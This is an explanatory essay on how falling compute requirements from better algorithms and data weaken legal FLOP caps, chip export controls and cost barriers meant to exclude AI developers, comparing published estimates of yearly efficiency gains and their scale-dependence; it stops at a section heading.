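# How algorithmic efficiency gains weaken compute limits on AI developers

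## What does it mean to exclude AI developers by compute, and why would the barrier weaken?

Neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and most other current AI, contain a large set of numbers called parameters. To train a network, a developer runs a program that repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters until the network does well on a mass of example data. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, and the total for one model is its training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers who use more training compute have generally produced more capable models, and the chips that supply it are expensive and come from few makers. Some policy researchers have therefore suggested that governments could keep private developers out of the most advanced AI by limiting the compute available to them.

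A fixed compute limit becomes less effective at excluding developers over time. Researchers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, so a capability that took a given amount of compute last year takes less this year. How much the limit weakens depends on its type and purpose.

For language models, a rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

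A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out the developer's earlier experiments and any training after the main run in which the model generates its own practice material, so it can seriously underestimate the total compute used for recent models.

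### Three kinds of barrier

A compute barrier is any arrangement that keeps developers out by denying them the compute they need. Outsiders are the developers it targets, from a handful of enthusiasts to a well-funded company.

The most direct way to exclude developers by compute is a law that bans training runs above a set number of FLOP or requires a licence for them. Laws with compute thresholds already exist, but their consequences are much milder. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and a developer who crosses it may still train but has to publish safety documents and report incidents.

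Chip controls work a step earlier, by limiting who may hold or rent the hardware in bulk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are a good point of control. A cluster big enough for a leading model fills a large data centre and draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Officials can measure and verify computing power, they can physically keep chips from a buyer, and a few firms dominate key steps of manufacture. Algorithms, data and trained models are harder to control because people can copy and share them. The barrier can therefore weaken even when a government withholds chips from an outsider, because it is much harder to withhold the ideas that let developers do more with each chip.

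In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), extended its chip controls on foreign companies from shipped chips to chips that a customer uses remotely. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. That is the peak output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Unlike a legal threshold in FLOP, which caps total computation, this kind of limit caps only its speed, so a developer can stay under it and still do a lot of computation by running the chips for longer. If 750 H100s ran for a year at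 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3 about thirty times.

Cost also excludes developers, even if no one intends it to. GPT-3 required at least $4.6 million of rented compute, according to an estimate cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Frontier models have since become far more expensive. New York's legislators used compute costs above $100 million as one criterion for a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

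### MAGIC, an exclusive project behind a compute cap

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an almost pure form of exclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) A single, highly secure facility backed by many states would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set size but could continue to work on narrow AI. They suggested a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for 2023, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

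Member states would enforce MAGIC's legal cap first through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. States would require these companies to prevent any run above the cap, and would check on one another. To make the moratorium last, members would also track chips, for instance through a directory, and impose export controls on states that stayed out or broke the rules. There were few parties to watch in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. They don't address whether states would agree to these measures.

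A compute cap works only while compute remains a good proxy for how advanced a model is. The proposal acknowledges that a cap may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build, so it would lower the cap over time. It also identifies a risk from the consortium's own research. The consortium's researchers might look for methods that get the same capability out of smaller opaque networks, because smaller ones are easier to keep within bounds. If such a method got out, other people could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. The proposal therefore has the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

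As of December 2026, no government is known to run a regime of this kind. The closest proposal before the US Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from two progressive lawmakers, Sanders and Casar. It would ban the most powerful systems outright and pause other advanced development until a new agency has written rules. Their summary defines the banned systems by what they can do and gives no figure in FLOP. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill is unlikely to pass.

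### How better methods move the line

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute yields. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one. Models of many sizes, all trained by one fixed recipe, form a rising curve. Improving the recipe, say by filtering the training data, moves the curve to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. If it moves by a factor of three, a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴, and a developer who still uses 3 × 10²⁴ gets what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ under the old recipe. These gains come from better data as well as better algorithms. According to the essay, data may account for the larger share, which makes "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer.

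The efficiency factor is the size of this shift over one year. With a factor of g, a capability that needs C FLOP today needs C/gᵗ after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the law limits outsiders to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The requirement must fall a hundredfold before outsiders can legally reach the capability, which takes two years if g is 10 and a little over four if g is 3. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, the cap keeps the capability out of outsiders' reach for between 14 months and a little over six and a half years.

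The graph shifts the whole curve by the same factor, which is a simplification. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so an outsider with a small budget would gain less than the headline factor.

Measuring the shift also requires choosing a level of capability. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the concern that the result depends on which benchmark, or standard test, the researcher picks. Pilz and colleagues similarly distinguish performance, a concrete metric such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, from capabilities, such as solving programming problems. A capability can appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly with compute. A government that wants to keep a particular capability from outsiders has to reason from curves that often measure something other than that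 capability.

Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation without changing the number of operations needed. Together with more efficient algorithms, it can greatly reduce the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200 times.

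The paper cites two other figures that let us roughly split the fall between hardware and algorithms. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the four years. The compute needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months, a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives about 160, which is close to the observed fall given that both rates are averages over longer periods.

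The split matters because each kind of barrier weakens by a different amount. A legal threshold set in FLOP weakens only by the factor of 40, while a barrier based on cost alone weakens by the full factor of 160 or 200. The effect on chip controls depends on the unit they use. A limit on the number of chips loosens as each chip gets faster, but a limit on total processing performance, like the one in the American rule, does not. Cheaper hardware still makes a legal threshold harder to police, because more people can afford a cluster large enough to exceed it.

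### Catching up is easier than leading

The speed of algorithmic progress can mean either of two quantities, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an attempt to distinguish them. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a capability already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best attainable capability that comes from better algorithms and data rather than from more compute.

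Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe. Analysts can use the release dates, test scores and estimated training compute of published models to track how the least compute used to reach a given score falls over time. Estimating frontier progress requires guessing about something that never happened, such as how good a model someone could have built in 2012 with that year's methods and vastly more compute.

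Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help followers much more than the leader. Suppose nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation may let a follower match the best existing model with a small fraction of that compute, which moves the measured curve left. But as the Epoch AI essay points out in a note, it doesn't help the leader get a better model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is achievable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that one company's success inspires others to try, and that its methods may spread too. However, if extra compute improves frontier models very little, a better algorithm there could be equivalent to an especially large multiple of compute. It is unclear how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

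Catch-up progress is the rate that matters for excluding outsiders, because they don't need to discover anything new. By the time a government worries about a specific capability, the leader's model usually has it already, and the barrier works only until a training run small enough to stay under the compute limit can reproduce it. However, the measured rates come from a fairly open market, where followers can query the leaders' models and sometimes download them. If a project like MAGIC kept its models locked away, outsiders would have no new models to distil from and might catch up more slowly than these rates suggest.

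### Below a fixed line, or behind the leader

A government may use a barrier to keep outsiders below a fixed dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon, or to keep them behind the leader. MAGIC mostly serves the first aim, since its purpose is to stop anyone outside it from building a system that could cause a catastrophe. American chip controls are aimed more at staying ahead. BIS justifies its November rule by threats to national security, but also lists continued US leadership in strategic technology as an objective.

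An efficiency gain can defeat one of these aims and leave the other intact. In the earlier example, the dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the outsider is limited to 10²⁴. If the leader has 10²⁶ and both use the same improving methods, a hundredfold gain lets the outsider train a model with that capability, so the fixed line fails. The leader still has a hundred times as much compute and, unless capability runs into a ceiling, a better model. Pilz and colleagues call the spread of a given capability to more developers the access effect, and the rise in what each developer can attain the performance effect.

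How much protection the lead provides depends on the type of threat. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer with a stronger model could use it to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be far easier than defence. If a model is capable enough to help design a pathogen, it remains so even when a stronger model exists elsewhere, so a developer with a two-year lead has only those two years to prepare before others reach the same capability.

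## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

How long such a lead lasts depends on the efficiency factor. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates for language models that range from about 3× to about 60× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2× to 6×, taken from one 2024 study. In the earlier example of a hundredfold gap, outsiders would reach the dangerous capability in a little over four years at 3× and in under 14 months at 60×.

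Much of the disagreement arises because researchers counted different things and covered different years. For a developer catching up with recent models, the evidence suggests a figure closer to 10× than 3×, but nobody can estimate it very precisely.

### Following the cheapest model

The oldest approach is to pick a score on one benchmark and track how the compute needed to reach it falls. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image classifiers in 2020 and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

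Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why estimates of how fast the required compute is falling depend heavily on the score models must reach. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly all of the gain. The estimated pace can vary about tenfold depending on the score chosen.

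One way round this is to repeat the measurement at many thresholds. Aaron Scher did so for language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. His models came out between March 2023 and September 2025. The procedure goes like this:

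1. Choose a score on the index, such as 20, and find the first model in the data to reach it. For 20 this is GPT-4, from March 2023.
2. Keep each later model that reaches the score with less training compute than any model before it. At 20 this leaves eight models in all, the last from July 2025.
3. Plot the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. At 20 the line drops by 0.93 powers of ten a year, which is a factor of 8.6.
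4. Repeat this at other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score is falling, for twelve different scores. Nine of the estimates are between 5× and 70× a year, but the full range is 2× to 30,000×. The median is 16×. He also calculated a weighted average of 57×, using his own judgement to give more weight to scores with better data and none to scores of 50 or above. The "60×" in the title comes from this average.

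The weighted average depends heavily on a single line, the factor of 30,000 for the score of 45. If we drop that score and keep the other weights, the average falls to about 25×, so the median is a safer summary. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted similar lines in ten overlapping bands of capability. The results ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They considered this method quite unreliable because each line rests on so few AI models, and used it only to check an estimate from a statistical model.

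### Fitting one equation to all the models

The statistical approach starts with an equation for how capability depends on compute and date. The analyst fits it to all the models at once and calculates the efficiency factor from the fit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022 to avoid picking a threshold, in effect averaging over thresholds. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this approach needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular mathematical form that is unlikely to be exactly right. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives Erdil and Besiroglu's result as a halving of the compute needed every nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, with an interval from 1.4× to 8×.

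*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It fits an equation that predicts a model's error on unseen text from its parameters, its training tokens and the year, so that the same parameters and tokens can yield a lower error in later years. Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho et al. found that the compute needed for a given error fell by a factor of about three each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

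Tadepalli gives the original interval for this estimate as a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8× to 6.3× a year, which matches the range in the *International AI Safety Report*. A recalculation with updated data gave a much wider interval, from 1.5× to 64×, according to the appendix of the Epoch AI essay. Policymakers who quote 2× to 6× are therefore using a more precise range than the study now supports.

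The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* brings the statistical approach up to 2025. Models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when the two are equal. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then relate capability to compute:

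capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability reflect compute alone. The average k is 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model with a compute estimate, and among models at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency factor is the amount of compute that would produce the same rise:

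e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is highly sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone to estimate k gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. When k is small, extra compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the estimated contribution of better recipes is larger. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the earlier generations.

Estimating k from all models together lowers the factor to 2.7×. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so this version attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better recipes. Another version, which includes the release date in the equation, gives 20×. The same data can therefore support either of the disputed figures, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

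All of these versions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the proportion varies with the size of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual single-rate model as misspecified because large runs have benefited more from progress.

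### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Among models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1 per cent more training compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45 per cent longer.

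From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. For compute alone to explain this, it would have had to grow about 14-fold a year. It grew about fourfold, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5. The uncertainty interval for that factor runs from about 2 to 37, and the researchers warn that two model families are a limited basis for generalising.

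The result depends strongly on how fast horizons are growing. Tadepalli estimates that they double every four to seven months. If they double every four months and the rest of the calculation is unchanged, the efficiency factor is about 24×. This is a rough extension of the method, but it suggests that a 3.5× average since 2019 doesn't rule out a much faster pace in the last few years.

### The estimates side by side

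| Estimate | Data | Factor per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019, one threshold | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers, statistical model | 2.5× | 1.4×–8× |
| Ho et al., 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.8×–6.3×; 1.5×–64× with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2×–37× |
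| Ho and colleagues, 2025, statistical model | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1×–50× across Llama families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted lines | Ten bands of capability | 10× (median) | 2×–400× across bands |
| Scher, 2025, fitted lines | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2×–30,000× across scores |
| Scher, 2025, overall view | The lines above and earlier research | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
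| Epoch AI essay, 2026 | Judgement on the literature | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

Some of the intervals are statistical, some show how results vary across thresholds or model families, and the last two are personal judgements.

The lower estimates for language models cover earlier years, and the lowest leaves out everything after pre-training. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a model that reasons at length before answering. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training adds another 3× a year in efficiency. Multiplying that by the 3× for pre-training gives 9×, close to the best guess in the Epoch AI essay. This is only weak support for that guess, because Anthropic published no reasoning for its figure.

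Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led both studies under his name, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He still thinks the compute needed probably falls several-fold a year, because different approaches keep producing similar estimates. He also offers a comparison that needs little statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models suggests an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

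### Two Qwen models, seven and a half months apart

Scher checked his result against a pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, its training took 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³), or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher added a tenth for post-training, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them per token, so its training took far less compute, about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In its reasoning mode, it outperforms the older model.

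The newer model therefore used about 11 times less compute. To turn this into a yearly factor, we raise it to the power of 12/7.5:

11^(12/7.5) ≈ 47

The true factor for equal capability would be somewhat higher, since the newer model is better. But annualizing over a short interval magnifies errors. If the elevenfold ratio were off by a factor of two, the yearly figure could be as low as about 15× or as high as about 140×.

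Part of the newer model's advantage comes from writing much longer answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher's best estimate is that running the index cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. However, the base versions of the two models, which were not trained to reason at length, performed about equally on another set of benchmarks. Most of the elevenfold saving therefore seems real and not just a shift of work from training to use. This is only one pair, though, and Scher chose it partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

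### What could be wrong with the measured rates

Progress can look faster than it was when the first model to reach a given capability used more compute than necessary. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and appears to have used much less compute. A week of algorithmic progress can't explain that difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million, in a year.

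One critic argued that Scher's results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic accepted that their claim had been wrong. The critic also suggested that estimates should treat catching up with an efficient leader separately from catching up with a wasteful one, and this suggestion still holds. A government that wants to know how soon outsiders could match an efficient leader should therefore expect the compute needed to fall more slowly than these averages suggest.

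Errors in the compute estimates can push the result in the same direction. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. Keeping only the model with the lowest estimate at each score tends to select underestimates. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200×, largely because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. When he used only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13× and the weighted average 47×. The data also leave out models that have no good compute estimate, such as OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute. Including o1 might make the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

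Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise scores more than general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories had publicly reported results with other benchmarks. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference that was not statistically significant and is small compared with the frontier's rise of about 0.55 units a year. Selective training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured progress, but the comparison can't rule out a problem common to both groups, such as test questions leaking into training data over time.

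Uncounted post-training compute is harder to assess. If newer models owe much of their ability to it, total training compute has fallen less than the published figures have. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though he doesn't argue for this in detail and names Grok 4 as an exception. Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that there isn't enough public data to work out a reliable trend.

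Reasoning models raise a related difficulty because they can reach a given score with less training by doing more computation each time someone uses them. Scher replies that the cost of use is usually too low to stop a malicious actor, and cites a study in which models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. His critic answers that today's models are still far from catastrophic capabilities, and that this cost does matter on the hardest tasks they can now do.

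### Laboratories differ in quality

The objection with the largest potential effect concerns the statistical models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho et al. treated all laboratories in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Some have better algorithms than others, and they take this into account when choosing how much compute and data to use. If laboratories with better algorithms also use larger datasets, the equation attributes to data some gains that came from algorithms, and it underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use smaller datasets, it overestimates progress. Either pattern is plausible. In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45 per cent a year, and the estimate was 16.5 per cent or 93 per cent depending on the direction of the correlation.

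Whitfill found one hint that the estimated rate of progress may be too high. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, give an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of more data, while Ho et al. estimated about 0.04. Since the logarithmic growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, it could be about nine times too high. An estimate of 3× a year would then fall to about 1.13× a year, and closing a hundredfold gap would take nearly 38 years. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

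Later studies partly answer the objection. Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill himself with Snodin and Becker, measured the return on compute within families of models that share a recipe, so differences in quality between laboratories can't distort that step. They still estimated rates of 6× and 3.5×. A rate as low as 1.13× is also hard to reconcile with the Qwen models or with gpt-oss-20b. But both studies also compare models from different laboratories, and they rely on very few families. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for cases where an outside event changed a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its algorithms.

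### A forecast that came due in September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the model that scored 65 with the least training compute would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one twentieth as much. His 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

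The critic who had raised the problem of outliers replied with a forecast of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. The central forecast implies a factor of about 13. The critic added that this measure probably overstates true catch-up progress.

The forecast's deadline has passed, but no published result appears to show whether it was right. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since the forecast was made, so a score of 65 today isn't comparable to a 65 in 2025. To check the forecast, someone would have to run the old benchmarks on the most efficient models released before the deadline and make good estimates of their training compute.

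Even then, the result might not show which of the two was more accurate, because their intervals overlap so much. It would be a better test of the older 3× estimate, which implies a requirement of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, outside the critic's interval and near the upper end of Scher's. On this measure, even the critic of Scher's method expected a fall about four times as large as the older rate implies.

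### Falling prices for finished models

The price of using AI is also falling quickly, but this is a separate trend from the fall in compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens used by the lowest available price per token. The trend estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost of a given score fell by about 5× to 10× a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, although the programming result rests on just 21 data points.

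Some of this fall in price comes from competition and cheaper hardware. To separate out the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about 3× a year, to algorithms.

This measures the cost of using a model, not of creating one, so its apparent agreement with the 3× that Ho et al. found for pre-training does not confirm that figure. The two costs can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as many tokens. Training compute doubles, but using the model takes about half as much compute per token. If the extra data makes up for the smaller size, users get the same capability at a lower price, but an outsider would need more compute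 to train such a model. A limit on training compute weakens only when the compute needed for training falls, while cheaper use mainly helps outsiders who already have a model.

The most capable models are becoming more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks grew by 3× to 18× a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. This weakens Scher's argument that the cost of use hardly matters. An outsider might match a frontier score after a small training run but still pay a lot each time they run the model on a hard task.

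## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do they reach small training runs?

The yearly rates in the previous section mostly describe developers with large budgets, and smaller ones may have gained less. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, and other gains depend on expensive data. At small scale, experiments and public training records suggest that the compute needed falls by about 1.6× to 2.2× a year, even including gains from better data. That is far below the 10× a year that seems plausible for recent models on benchmarks.

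### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

The clearest scale-dependent innovation is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once and computes how each one relates to the others.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. They compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting unseen text. To reach a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the Transformer needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the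 LSTM 26 times as much.

Two fitted curves describe this pattern. C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below on this text:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

At equal loss, the LSTM's compute grows as the Transformer's compute to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The saving is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power of 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

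The other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, switching to Chinchilla scaling barely reduces the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP but reduces it nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

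The researchers estimate that at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they treat as the compute frontier for 2025, the best recipe is 21,400 times as efficient as the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

### Smaller changes add little

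To see what other improvements contributed, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position, gave a gain of 1.44×. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17×. Moving a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave 1.87×, while newer schedules for the size of the training adjustments gave less than 1.05×.

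The gains also overlap. Multiplying the gains measured separately for four changes gives a combined gain of 3.4×, but when the researchers undid all four at once, the model needed only 1.33× as much compute. As compute increased, the loss of the model without these changes fell at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so the changes don't appear to become much more valuable in larger runs.

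### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The headline figure is for training at 10²³ FLOP, but nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the figure depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude.

Over that distance, small errors in the slopes change the total a lot. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues first estimated a total gain of 6,930×, compared with the 22,000× implied by Ho et al. Their revised estimate is 3,360×, but it falls to 485× or rises to 35,860× if the difference between the two slopes changes by 25 per cent in either direction. They also found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

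The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that, in speech models, Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The two changes also remain the main source of progress across the range of slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### What this means for a small budget

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the LSTM and Transformer experiments that efficiency at around 10¹⁸ FLOP rose 155-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is 1.58× a year, compared with the first version's estimate of 2.2× at the frontier. At the slower rate, closing a hundredfold gap in compute would take about ten years.

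Much of this gain is also no longer available to anyone who already uses a Transformer. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then done nothing except buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their models would have appeared to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but would have shown no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Switching to a Transformer can't further reduce the compute an outsider needs to match a leader's recent model, because that model is already a Transformer.

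A new scale-dependent method could still help a well-funded outsider. The saving grows with the compute a capability used to take, so such a method might cut a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP a hundredfold but barely change one of 10¹⁸ FLOP. A company with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match the old frontier, while a hobbyist would gain almost nothing. Scale-dependence therefore protects more against small groups than against firms that train just below a legal cap.

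Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this scale dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective.

### Testing improvements at two sizes

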